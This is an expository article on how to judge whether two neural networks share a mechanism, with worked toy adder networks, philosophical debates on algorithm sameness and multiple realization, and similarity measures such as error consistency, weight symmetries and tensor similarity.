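# Criteria for judging that two neural networks implement the same mechanism

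## What a mechanism is and how two networks can share one

Two artificial neural networks share a mechanism when they arrive at their answers in the same way. They can give the same answers without sharing a mechanism, just as two clerks can get the same total when one adds a column of figures from the top and the other from the bottom. Judging whether two networks share a mechanism is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this research to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Two compiled programs can differ in almost every byte and still come from the same source, and two networks can similarly have different parameters but share a mechanism.

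Researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to a footnote in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). As a working definition, we can start with the one Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Understanding AI from the Inside*: a "mechanism" is the way a network's internal quantities, and the operations on them, fit together to produce a particular behaviour.

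### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple parts called *units*, or neurons, each of which holds one number at a time. The units are arranged in *layers*. The first layer takes the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a set of numbers standing for a word. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed factors, called *weights*, and adds the products. It usually then passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer gives the output.

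Training starts from random weights and adjusts them gradually until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are about right. Two training runs that start from different random weights therefore end with different weights, even when the task, data and network design are identical.

A unit's *activation* is the number it outputs on a given input. A layer's *representation* is the pattern of its activations over a set of inputs. For a layer of two units, each input is a point on a plane, with the two activations as its coordinates. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, so the points lie in a space with that many dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a weighted combination of units.

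A *feature* is a unit or direction that responds to one identifiable property of the input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) takes many of its examples from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Some of its units respond to curved edges at one orientation, and similar units cover the other orientations. Another unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no known common theme. This is partly why researchers look for features along directions as well as in single units.

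A network's computational graph shows which quantities feed into which. A *circuit* is the part of that graph that produces a given behaviour. For example, InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars. It uses earlier features that detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Those features, the car unit and the weights between them form a small circuit.

### Explaining a network by an algorithm

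A circuit diagram shows which parts of a network take part in a behaviour, but not what they compute. To explain the computation, researchers propose an algorithm and claim that the network carries it out. Several algorithms can usually do the same task. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* gives the example of quicksort and mergesort, which put a list into the same order by different steps.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced one way to make such a claim exact and illustrated it with a network that adds three numbers. One algorithm for this task adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to that partial sum. The partial sum is a *causal variable*, meaning that we can set it to another value and see what follows. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the partial sum is 3 and the answer is 6. If we overwrite the partial sum with 9, the value it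 would have for the inputs 4, 5 and 6, and leave the third number as 3, the algorithm must answer 9 + 3 = 12.

The claim about the network is then that some group of its activations encodes the partial sum, so copying those activations from a run on 4, 5 and 6 into a run on 1, 2 and 3 will make the network output 12 too. The network's output has to match the algorithm's for every pair of inputs, and a full explanation also needs a matching claim about the activations that carry the third number.

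This standard is demanding because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. Geiger and colleagues constructed a simple network in which a probe (a small model trained to read a quantity off the activations) finds such information. Reproducing a network's outputs is no more reliable as evidence of its mechanism. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) separate explanations that match a network's outputs from those that also match its internal steps, and they count only the latter as faithful to the network.

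### Three networks that add

Three tiny networks, P, Q and R, illustrate the difficulty. Each takes three numbers a, b and c, has a middle layer of two units, and outputs a + b + c. None of them uses a non-linear function, so every step is just multiplication and addition.

| Network | First middle unit | Second middle unit | How the output reads the middle layer | Middle layer for inputs 1, 2, 3 |
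|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | a + b | c | first + second | (3, 3) |
| Q | a | b + c | first + second | (1, 5) |
| R | (a + b + c)/√2 | (a + b − c)/√2 | √2 × first | (4.24, 0) |

P adds the first two numbers first, and Q adds the last two first. R is P with its middle layer rotated. If P's two activations are plotted as a point, turning that point by 45 degrees and flipping one axis gives R's activations. The flip only reverses the sign of the second activation, so "rotation" here covers both steps. R's readout changes to match. The rotation loses no information, because adding R's two activations and dividing by √2 gives a + b, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives c.

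Judged by function, all three networks share a mechanism because they give the same output on every input. Comparing their outputs therefore cannot distinguish them.

P and R come apart as soon as one looks at single units. No unit of R holds a + b, and none holds c. Someone who read R one unit at a time would report that its first unit computes the whole total in one go and that its second unit is idle, since the output ignores it. That is a different story from the one P's units suggest, although a single fixed rotation carries every pattern of activation in P to the corresponding pattern in R. (The total is present in P's middle layer too. It lies along the diagonal, where a unit-by-unit reading would miss it.)

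Whether P and R share a mechanism therefore depends on whether the choice of axes is part of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues give a reason for deciding this case by case. Where a non-linear function acts on each unit separately, the individual units have a special role in the computation. Where no operation singles them out, one can rotate the whole layer and adjust the weights around it without changing the computation. This is true of P and R, so it is reasonable to ignore the rotation. If both networks replaced negative activations in the middle layer with zero, however, P would be unaffected as long as its inputs were not negative. R's second activation is negative whenever c is larger than a + b, and setting it to zero would make a + b unrecoverable from the layer, although the output would still be correct. The rotation would then no longer relate P's activations to R's.

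Networks that differ roughly as P and R do also occur in practice. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared small networks trained from different random starts to track nested brackets, and then nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model (a network that predicts the next word or word fragment of a text). A dictionary of features fitted to one network's activations did worse on another's than guessing the average activation every time. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of data, it worked almost as well as on the network it came from. This is good evidence that the representations match up to a rotation, but weaker evidence that the networks share a mechanism, because later layers could still use matching features differently.

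P and Q differ in another way, by using different partial sums. When the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and then 2, 1, 3, P's middle layer is (3, 3) both times, because swapping a and b doesn't change their sum. Q's is (1, 5) and then (2, 4). No rotation or other formula can turn P's layer into Q's, because P has already added a and b together, while Q keeps them separate.

However, the two networks become alike if we rename Q's inputs. If we call its first number c and its third a, Q's middle layer holds (c, a + b), which is P's middle layer with the units in reverse order. Under a loose enough description, both networks add two neighbouring numbers and then add the remaining one.

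The renaming is probably harmless for three interchangeable numbers on a page, but it may matter in a network that reads from left to right. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, and tested each layer for each possible partial sum. Up to the fourth layer the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 only the total remained. In between, no partial sum described the network fully, but the sum of the first two numbers did better than the others. They suggest this is likely because GPT-2 can use the first number while it processes the second but cannot yet use the third. In such a network the order of the numbers affects the computation, so a criterion that lets one swap "first" and "last" ignores a real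 difference. The experiment also points to a limit of the toy case, since P and Q each follow one order of addition on every input, whereas GPT-2 seems to hold different quantities for different inputs.

In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis: what a system computes, by what algorithm and representation, and in what physical or numerical form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these levels to neural networks. P, Q and R agree at the first level. P and R plausibly agree on the algorithm as well and differ in numerical form. But the levels do not determine whether P and Q run two algorithms or one algorithm with its inputs relabelled. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argued that no single relation between programs captures the intuitive idea of "the same algorithm". Even renaming a program's variables can matter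 for some purposes, since extremely long names would crash a real compiler. They concluded that different purposes yield different notions of sameness. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, reach a similar conclusion for neural networks, that sameness makes sense only relative to a chosen level of abstraction.

### Why it matters whether mechanisms are shared

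Explaining a network takes a lot of work, and most detailed explanations so far are of small networks. Rai and colleagues point out that if the same features and circuits form in other networks, what researchers learn from a toy model can carry over to large models that nobody has examined. Otherwise, each network needs its own investigation for each task. Sun and Toneva want to show that a small model and a large one share a mechanism, then study the small one instead. On one sentence-completion task, their method matched a Pythia model of 160 million weights with one of 2.8 billion.

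In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image-recognition networks from different random starts to see whether they learned the same features. Some features appeared reliably, while others appeared in one network but not another. Olah and colleagues later proposed the general hypothesis of *universality*, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", though they called their own evidence for it anecdotal.

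The hypothesis is ambiguous in the same way as the example of the three adding networks. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which networks converge on the same algorithms, from a strong form, in which their representations also converge. If half of a hundred training runs produced P and the other half produced R, the results would support the weak form. Whether they also supported the strong form would depend on whether a rotation counts as a difference.

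Researchers also use recurrence, the reappearance of a mechanism in independently trained networks, to argue for or against an explanation. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied networks that add numbers on a clock face, so that 10 plus 4 gives 2. Earlier researchers had proposed a mechanism that could perform this task in theory. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that it cannot arise under certain conditions, found that trained networks meet those conditions overwhelmingly often, and concluded that the mechanism does not arise in practice. Such arguments count cases across many networks, so their reliability depends on the criterion for calling two cases the same.

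Researchers have compared networks by their input-output functions, by the representations in whole layers, by individual units and features, by feeding one network's activity into another, by the causal variables of a proposed algorithm, and by circuits.

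## Stating what counts as the same before measuring

Before using any of these comparisons, a researcher has to decide what would count as a match, because "P and Q share a mechanism" is an incomplete claim. It leaves out five things:

- the level of detail, or how finely we describe each network
- the permitted transformations, or which differences we agree to ignore
- the inputs on which the match has to hold
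- the tolerance, or how far a match may fall short of perfect
- the null comparison, a pair of networks known not to share the mechanism, which we score with the same test

The full claim is that the two networks, described at *(level of detail)* and allowing for *(permitted transformations)*, match on *(inputs)* to within *(tolerance)*, and that *(null comparison)* does not match.

To fill it in for P and Q, we need a test. A simple one is to find the linear formula that best predicts one network's middle layer from the other's and record how much of the variation it recovers. For the null comparison, we can pair P with a fourth network that starts by adding the first and last numbers, so its middle layer holds a + c and b.

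| Part of the claim | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Quantities held in the middle layer | The same |
| Permitted transformations | Any reversible linear map of the middle layer; swapping the names "first" and "last" for one network's inputs | Any reversible linear map of the middle layer |
| Inputs | All 1,000 triples of whole numbers from 1 to 10 | The same |
| Tolerance | At least 99% of the variation recovered, in both directions | The same |
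| Null comparison | P and the network that holds a + c and b | The same |
| Score of P and Q | 100% | 67% |
| Score of the null comparison | 67% | 67% |

The two versions differ only in whether we may swap "first" and "last", and that reverses the verdict.

The score is 67% because P holds a and b only as the sum a + b. The best estimate of a is half that sum, which recovers half the variance in a. The best estimate of b + c is c plus half of a + b, which recovers three-quarters. Since b + c has twice the variance of a, the overall figure is two-thirds. The null comparison gives exactly the same score, so 67% does not indicate substantial agreement. Allowing any renaming of the inputs would require a different null comparison, because the fourth network would then match P perfectly.

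The choice of inputs can matter just as much. If the middle number is always zero, the middle layers of P and Q both hold a and c, so a researcher who tested only such inputs would find a perfect match without any transformation.

The right level of detail depends on what we want to explain. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn uses a calculator as an example. If its printing is faint, the explanation is electrical or mechanical. If it takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but adds both equally fast, the explanation lies in its algorithm. In *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), Pylyshyn quotes a warning from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems. If a description is too coarse, the important processing happens inside one of its steps. If it is too fine, individual choices look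 arbitrary because the plan that determines them is at a higher level. A full list of a network's weights is too fine in this way.

Choosing a tolerance is easier with networks whose algorithms we already know. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and the other two rely on counting. They built each algorithm into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and made 100 variants of each. Their score is close to 1 when two sets of variants can't be told apart by their representations, and close to 0 when they can. Variants of the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group, but 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. A score of 0.43 would be hard to interpret on its own, but knowing the algorithms lets a researcher choose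 either a loose tolerance that treats all sorting algorithms as one mechanism or a strict one that separates them.

### The two degenerate ends

If only the input-output function counts, P, Q and R still match, but so do the fourth network and a table listing the answers to all 1,000 sums. Every correct network matches every other, so a match shows only that both are correct.

Now suppose that two networks count as the same only if all their weights match. If we double the activation of P's first middle unit and halve the weight from that unit to the output, the network still computes a + b and then adds c, but it no longer counts as the same as P. There are infinitely many such versions of P, so two training runs will almost never produce the same one.

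In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky places every notion of "the same algorithm" between two extremes and chooses one in the middle. Under that definition, two programs that differ only in the order of two unrelated steps are the same algorithm. Yanofsky accepts that others may choose differently, calling the choice "really a subjective decision".

Sun and Toneva's formal definition of equivalent interpretations can be very strict or very loose. If the description of a network is its own complete circuit and we allow only one alignment map (the function that matches activity to the variables it encodes), exactly one set of weights fits. If the description gives only the overall function and we allow every alignment map, any circuit fits. They also cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, allowing every alignment map makes any circuit fit even a detailed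 description.

Network design is a poor guide to mechanism, though it might seem to be a natural middle level. In *Measuring Neural Network Similarity*, Kist (2026) gives the example of a network with two inputs, two middle units and one output, which can compute "and", "or" or "exclusive or" (one input but not both) depending on its weights.

### Weak and strong equivalence of programs

Cognitive scientists faced a similar choice when they wrote programs to model human thought, since a program can give the same answers as a person by a different method. Two processes are *weakly equivalent* if they have the same inputs and outputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm. The terms date back at least to Rosenberg and Mackintosh's *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation* (1974). Pylyshyn argued that a program must be strongly equivalent to a mental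 process to explain it.

Pylyshyn's account starts from the *functional architecture*, the set of operations a system performs as single steps. A system runs an algorithm directly only if each of the algorithm's steps corresponds to one of those operations. This helps explain the disagreement about P and R. If the basic operation is what a single unit does, P adds the first two numbers directly and R does not, but if the basic operation can read any direction in a layer, both networks have a + b available. Choosing the basic operations fixes the level of detail and many of the permitted transformations.

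An outside observer may not know the basic operations, so Pylyshyn also proposed a test called *complexity equivalence*, which compares how the number of steps changes with the input. The test ignores the total number of steps because that depends on the machine. A machine that can fetch a table entry by name needs about the same number of steps however long the table is. A Turing machine, an idealised computer that stores symbols along a tape, can imitate this method, but its number of steps grows with the square of the number of entries.

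This test is in some respects stricter than intuition. It treats two searches that go through the same list in different orders as different, although many theorists would call them one algorithm. Pylyshyn considered passing the test necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. The test is of little use for P, Q and R because each performs the same number of operations on every input, as does any network that passes a fixed-size input once through its layers.

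Critics objected that psychologists observe only behaviour, so they can never tell which of two weakly equivalent models is right. Pylyshyn replied that some behaviour is evidence about the process as well as its result. Reaction times indicate how much processing a problem takes, and people who think aloud may report intermediate steps. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* rejects this defence. It argues that researchers can't choose among such models unless the models' states correspond to types of brain state, and that they must therefore study mental procedures and the brain together. This obstacle is much smaller for artificial networks because researchers can record and overwrite every activation, but they still have to decide which activations stand for which quantities.

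### Why no single definition of "the same algorithm" works

Even if we can see every step of two computations, we still have to decide which differences between them matter. Blass and colleagues illustrate this with Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual modern version divides one number by the other and keeps the remainder. Euclid's own version subtracts repeatedly, taking several steps to do what division does in one. Most mathematicians would still call both versions the Euclidean algorithm.

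Their example also shows that a lower-level description can hide a difference. On a Turing machine that writes each number as a row of strokes, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so the two versions can become the same program.

One response, which Udi Boker suggested to them, is to count two algorithms as the same when they go through the same states by the same transitions. They answered that this is too strict, because it separates the two versions of Euclid's algorithm, which people can reasonably regard as the same algorithm.

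If A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A should be the same as C, but judgements of sameness don't always follow this rule. Blass and colleagues describe sorting a stack of exam papers by dividing it into small piles, sorting each pile by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the piles. Each slight increase in pile size hardly seems to change the algorithm. But with one paper in each pile the method is mergesort, and with all the papers in one pile it is insertion sort, which most people consider a different algorithm.

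Any tolerance above zero creates this problem for neural networks. P puts all of the middle number b into its first unit, and Q puts all of it into its second. We can place nine more networks between them, each moving another tenth of b from the first unit to the second. All eleven add correctly. Each one's middle layer recovers more than 99% of the variation in its neighbour's, so every neighbouring pair passes the test in the table even without swapping "first" and "last". But P and Q score only 67% with each other. A researcher who grouped networks by linking each one to its nearest match would put P and Q in the same group. Comparing every network with one reference network is safer, although the groups then depend on the reference we choose.

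### When different parts make a different kind

Philosophers of mind have a similar debate about *multiple realization*, the idea that physically different systems can have the same mental state. Hilary Putnam argued that humans, octopuses and imaginary silicon-based Martians could be psychologically alike despite being very different physically. If so, a mental state such as pain can't be identical with one type of brain state.

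This argument needs a standard for when two physical systems are different enough. In *On Multiple Realization* (2017), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro say that anyone who uses multiple realization to reject mind-brain identity owes an account of relevant similarity and difference. A slightly longer minute hand, for instance, does not make a watch a different kind of watch. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, propose four conditions for saying that two types of thing realize the same kind in different ways:

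1. One system of classification puts them in the same kind.
2. Another system puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in the second system are among those that unite them in the first.
4. The difference between them is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

*The Multiple Realization Book* explains the conditions with corkscrews. Two corkscrews of different colours fail the third condition, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. Two that differ slightly in handle length fail the fourth, even though handle length is relevant to pulling corks. Levin (2016), reviewing the book, explains that a corkscrew with one hinged lever and a corkscrew with two levers meet all four.

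P and Q plausibly meet all four as well, if the second system classifies networks by their partial sums. Both networks are adders, but they hold different partial sums, and those sums help produce the total. They also differ by more than we could get by doubling a unit of P and halving its outgoing weight.

R is a harder case. Its output doesn't depend on its second unit, so that unit looks irrelevant. If we discard it, we lose a + b. But if we allow rotations first, R's whole middle layer matches P's. Whether P and R count as the same therefore depends on whether we ignore unused units or rotations first, though both steps seem harmless.

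Another of Polger and Shapiro's cases suggests caution when comparing networks that are not equally accurate. Experimenters rewired the brains of developing ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the area that normally processes sound. The ferrets could see, but not as well as normal ferrets, so they may not be an example of the same ability realized in two ways. Levin reports the argument that their vision was normal only to the extent that the rewired cells had come to resemble the usual visual ones. Similarly, a difference between two neural networks' circuits may explain only why one network is more accurate. Comparing networks that perform equally well avoids this problem.

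The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes several objections to the four conditions. Danny Booth and Mark Couch argue that the conditions rely too heavily on scientists' classifications, since scientists disagree about how to classify things and sometimes leave the question to philosophers. Polger and Shapiro reply that these classifications are fallible evidence of real distinctions, as in any science. This reply is weaker for neural networks because researchers do not yet have an established classification of mechanisms, so they have to state the one they are using.

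Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the conditions come from toy examples such as corkscrews, and that the fourth would probably exclude many cases in which a living system keeps working after its parts change. A review of *The Multiple Realization Book* from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science also suggests looking beyond artefacts for important natural cases. Trained networks fall between artefacts and living systems, because engineers design the layers but don't assign functions to the units.

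Levin finds the conditions plausible but worries that they can make identity too easy to establish. If a silicon machine counts as relevantly similar to a brain, the standard for similarity must be very loose. The conditions are also hard to apply consistently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Polger and Shapiro denied in 2012 that camera eyes and compound eyes were a case of multiple realization, then used them in 2016 as an example that meets the conditions. In the earlier work, they argued that the two types of eye do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, and do different things when described finely. Whether the eyes met the conditions therefore depended on the level of detail, which had to be fixed first.

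### Likeness by descent and by convergence

None of these standards addresses why two systems are alike. Biologists call likeness inherited from a common ancestor *homology* and likeness that evolved separately *homoplasy*. The wings of birds and insects are an example of homoplasy, or convergence.

Kist applies these terms to the designs of image-recognition networks. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are homologous because they are versions of one design with different numbers of layers. Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters, while vision transformers divide it into patches and relate the patches to each other. These two types are an example of convergence. Kist cites Raghu and colleagues, who found that the two develop different features in early layers but more similar representations in later ones.

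The distinction is useful because the same similarity score can be evidence for different things. If one network is a copy of another with a little extra training, a shared mechanism is almost no evidence that the task favours that mechanism. It is stronger evidence when the two networks arrived at the mechanism separately. Shapiro argued that studies comparing corresponding brain structures in different species were a poor test of multiple realization because those structures were homologous, and that researchers should look for brains that differ but have similar visual abilities. Similarly, comparing many training runs of one design can't show whether a mechanism depends on that design.

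Kist describes the analogy as conceptual, since networks do not inherit traits as organisms do. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 share a blueprint, but if each starts training from random weights, neither inherits learned features from the other or from a common ancestor. A curve detector that appears in both is therefore homologous in that it sits within a shared blueprint, but convergent in that each network learned it independently. Inheritance is closer to literal when developers continue training from an existing network's weights, because the new network starts with everything the old one had learned.

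Kist also proposes a family tree of designs based on structural similarity. Biologists often must infer ancestry from likeness, and convergence can mislead them. Developers can usually record a neural network's ancestry directly, including its design, starting weights and training data. These records help show how independent two networks are, which is a matter of degree. Two networks that start from different random weights but train on the same photographs may share a feature because of something peculiar to those photographs.

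## Testing whether two networks compute the same function

Two networks are *functionally equivalent* if they give the same output for every input. This is weak equivalence applied to networks, and it is the weakest standard for a shared mechanism. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) distinguishes equivalence between networks of different designs, as when engineers remove superfluous units from a network, from equivalence between two settings of the weights within one design.

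For P, Q and R, the formulas settle the matter. With larger networks, researchers usually compare outputs on a sample of inputs.

### Agreement on answers and on errors

The usual check is to run both networks on held-out inputs, which neither network saw in training, and count how often their answers match. If both networks are accurate, a high count means little. Suppose each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. They will both be right on 81% of inputs and both wrong on another 1%, an overlap of 82% by chance alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a score they call *error consistency*:

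error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

If the two networks overlap on 91% of inputs, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. The score is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they overlap completely.

Geirhos and colleagues used the score to compare sixteen image-recognition networks with people on silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks' errors overlapped with each other even more than people's did. The overlap between networks and people was close to chance for the line drawings and the mixed pictures, which suggests that networks and people recognise objects differently. High overlap would be weaker evidence of a shared strategy, since Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary for one but not sufficient. The score is undefined for P,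 Q and R because they make no errors, so the expected overlap is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

Error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores the *output distribution*, the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one model that assigns 49% to the first of two options and 51% to the second, and another that assigns the reverse. The models choose different answers although their distributions are almost identical. Goel and colleagues propose an alternative score, CAPA, which takes the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own distribution, and then corrects for chance.

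CAPA measures how far models' mistakes overlap, not whether their functions are equal. Two identical copies of a model that assigns 50% to each of two options on every question get a CAPA of 0, because their random draws would match half the time, as chance predicts. A distance between the models' output distributions is a better test of equivalence because it is zero when the distributions are identical.

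Shared errors may also have causes other than a shared mechanism. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. But models may choose an especially plausible wrong option for different reasons, and the one-third baseline does not account for some wrong options being more plausible than others. CAPA's correction for chance also assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead estimates the expected agreement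 from other models' wrong answers to the same question, which is a better null comparison.

### Differences outside the test set

However we score agreement, a finite test can't establish that two networks agree on the inputs it leaves out. Suppose we give P a third middle unit that computes c − 10, replaces negative results with zero, and adds the result to the output. The new unit outputs zero on all 1,000 triples of whole numbers from 1 to 10, so the enlarged network matches P on every one. But when c is 12, its output is 2 higher than P's.

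Ordinary training can produce such differences by accident. In the image-recognition experiments of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), changing only the random seed produced networks that performed similarly on ordinary held-out images but substantially differently on corrupted ones. The effect is not universal. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark that tests networks on data from new settings, found that accuracy varied between runs by a standard deviation of 2.6% on the new data and 2.0% on familiar data, excluding two datasets whose new data were naturally more variable. The benchmark's training data come from several settings, which may make runs more consistent on new data. These figures measure only accuracy, and two runs with the same accuracy can fail on different inputs.

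A proof could establish that two networks agree on every input. Subtracting one network's output from the other's gives a third network, and the original two are equivalent if the third always outputs zero. Results in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) show how hard this is to check. Each unit in a ReLU network replaces negative numbers with zero, which puts a bend in the function where the unit switches on. With one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), we can group the units that bend the function in the same place and check whether their bends cancel. If they all do, the function reduces to a linear formula, and we can read off whether it is zero.

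This shortcut fails for networks with two hidden layers. Stargalla and colleagues show how to turn any formula of true-or-false variables into a network that outputs zero everywhere exactly when no assignment of the variables makes the formula true. Checking equivalence is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a formula can be true. It is quick to verify that two networks differ on a given input, but no known method can always find such an input, or rule one out, in time polynomial in the size of the networks. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem remains hard when the outputs may differ within a tolerance. These are worst-case results, so particular pairs of networks may still be easy to check.

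### Weight symmetries

Many different sets of weights give the same function, so comparing two networks' weights directly is not enough to tell whether they compute the same function. A *weight symmetry* is a change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes two for ReLU networks. We can reorder the units in a hidden layer, provided their weights move with them. We can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, because tripling a number before ReLU replaces negatives with zero has the same effect as tripling it afterwards.

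We can make three changes, one at a time, to a network with inputs x and y and two hidden ReLU units. In the table, max(0, x) is x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

| Network | First unit | Second unit | Output | Output for x = 2, y = 5 | Cosine with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | max(0, 3x) | max(0, y) | first + 2 × second | 16 | 1 |
| Units swapped | max(0, y) | max(0, 3x) | 2 × first + second | 16 | 0.27 |
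| First unit rescaled | max(0, x) | max(0, y) | 3 × first + 2 × second | 16 | 0.73 |
| One sign changed | max(0, 3x) | max(0, y) | first − 2 × second | −4 | 0.47 |

The last column gives the *cosine similarity* of the weights. We write each network's six weights as a list, multiply matching entries, add the products, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths. The original's list is (3, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2), and swapping the units gives (0, 1, 3, 0, 2, 1). The products add up to 4 and each list has length √15, so the score is 4/15, or 0.27. Changing one sign in the original gives a different function but a higher score, 0.47, so cosine similarity of raw weights ranks these networks incorrectly.

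One remedy is to undo the symmetries before comparing the networks. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) does this for pairs of ReLU layers of the same design. It scales each unit's weights to a standard length, pairs each unit with its best match, and averages the distances between matched units. This would account for the swapping and rescaling in the table's networks.

Allowing for order and scale would not deal with every symmetry. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes two that change the number of units. One adds a unit whose outgoing weights are zero, like R's idle second unit, and the other duplicates a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. A less obvious symmetry arises when a unit in a deeper layer always receives a negative input. The unit never switches on, so its outgoing weights can take any value. *Reverse-Engineering Deep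 ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that networks with symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling are too common to dismiss as rare exceptions. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), it was still unknown exactly which networks have them. Two networks may therefore compute the same function even if their weights still differ after we allow for order and scale.

### How tensor similarity works

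Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, get round these obstacles by changing the kind of network. They want a measure that meets three criteria:

- *Data independence:* it depends on the model and not on a sample of inputs.
- *Symmetry invariance:* it ignores changes to the weights that leave the function the same.
- *Tractability:* it is cheap enough to calculate for large networks.

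They think that no measure can meet all three for today's standard networks, so they replace the usual non-linear functions with multiplication. Their basic building block is the *bilinear layer*. It has two sets of incoming weights, U and V, each of which turns the input x into a list of weighted sums. The layer multiplies the two lists entry by entry (written ⊙), and a third set of weights, W, combines the products:

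output = W(Ux ⊙ Vx)

The input includes an extra entry fixed at 1, so each output can contain constant and linear terms as well as products of two inputs. Each output is a polynomial of degree two, which a finite table of coefficients describes completely. Stacking the tables for all outputs gives a three-dimensional array of numbers, or *tensor*. *Tensor similarity* compares two such tensors in three steps.

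1. Multiply out the weights to get the coefficients. This removes the effects of reordering and rescaling hidden units, since each coefficient is a sum over all of them.
2. Symmetrise the table. One layer might compute x × y and another y × x. The coefficient 1 then stands in row x, column y of one table and in row y, column x of the other, and the tables have a cosine of 0 although the functions are equal. Averaging each entry with its mirror image puts ½ in both places in both tables.
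3. Take the *normalised inner product*, which is the cosine similarity of the two symmetrised tensors. For x × y and y × x it is now 1.

After symmetrisation, each polynomial has exactly one table, and two tables have a cosine of 1 only if one is a positive multiple of the other. So the score is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. For example, a network that always doubles P's answer scores 1 with P, although it gets almost every sum wrong. In a classifier, multiplying the outputs by a positive factor leaves the highest-ranked answer unchanged but alters the model's confidence in it.

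Scores below 1 depend on the choice of inner product. The functions x² and y² have no coefficients in common, so they score 0 under the steps above, even though both are never negative and their outputs are often similar. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore adjust the inner product with what they call a *Gaussian metric*. The adjusted inner product equals the average product of the two networks' outputs when each input number is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of x² × y² is then 1 and the average of x² × x² is 3, so x² and y² score 1/3. The calculation needs only the weights, and the guarantee about a score of 1 still holds.

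The measure thus needs no data, but it assumes a particular range of inputs. To see how much this matters, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small bilinear networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. Tensor similarity and the similarity of actual outputs had a correlation above 0.9 for eight of them, but only 0.61 for the ninth. In the ninth, the last number was always −10 and so almost never the second-highest, which left many weights with no effect on the answers that mattered. Two networks can also differ considerably despite a high score. If we scale their outputs to the same overall size, a score of 0.99 still allows a typical difference of about 14% of that size.

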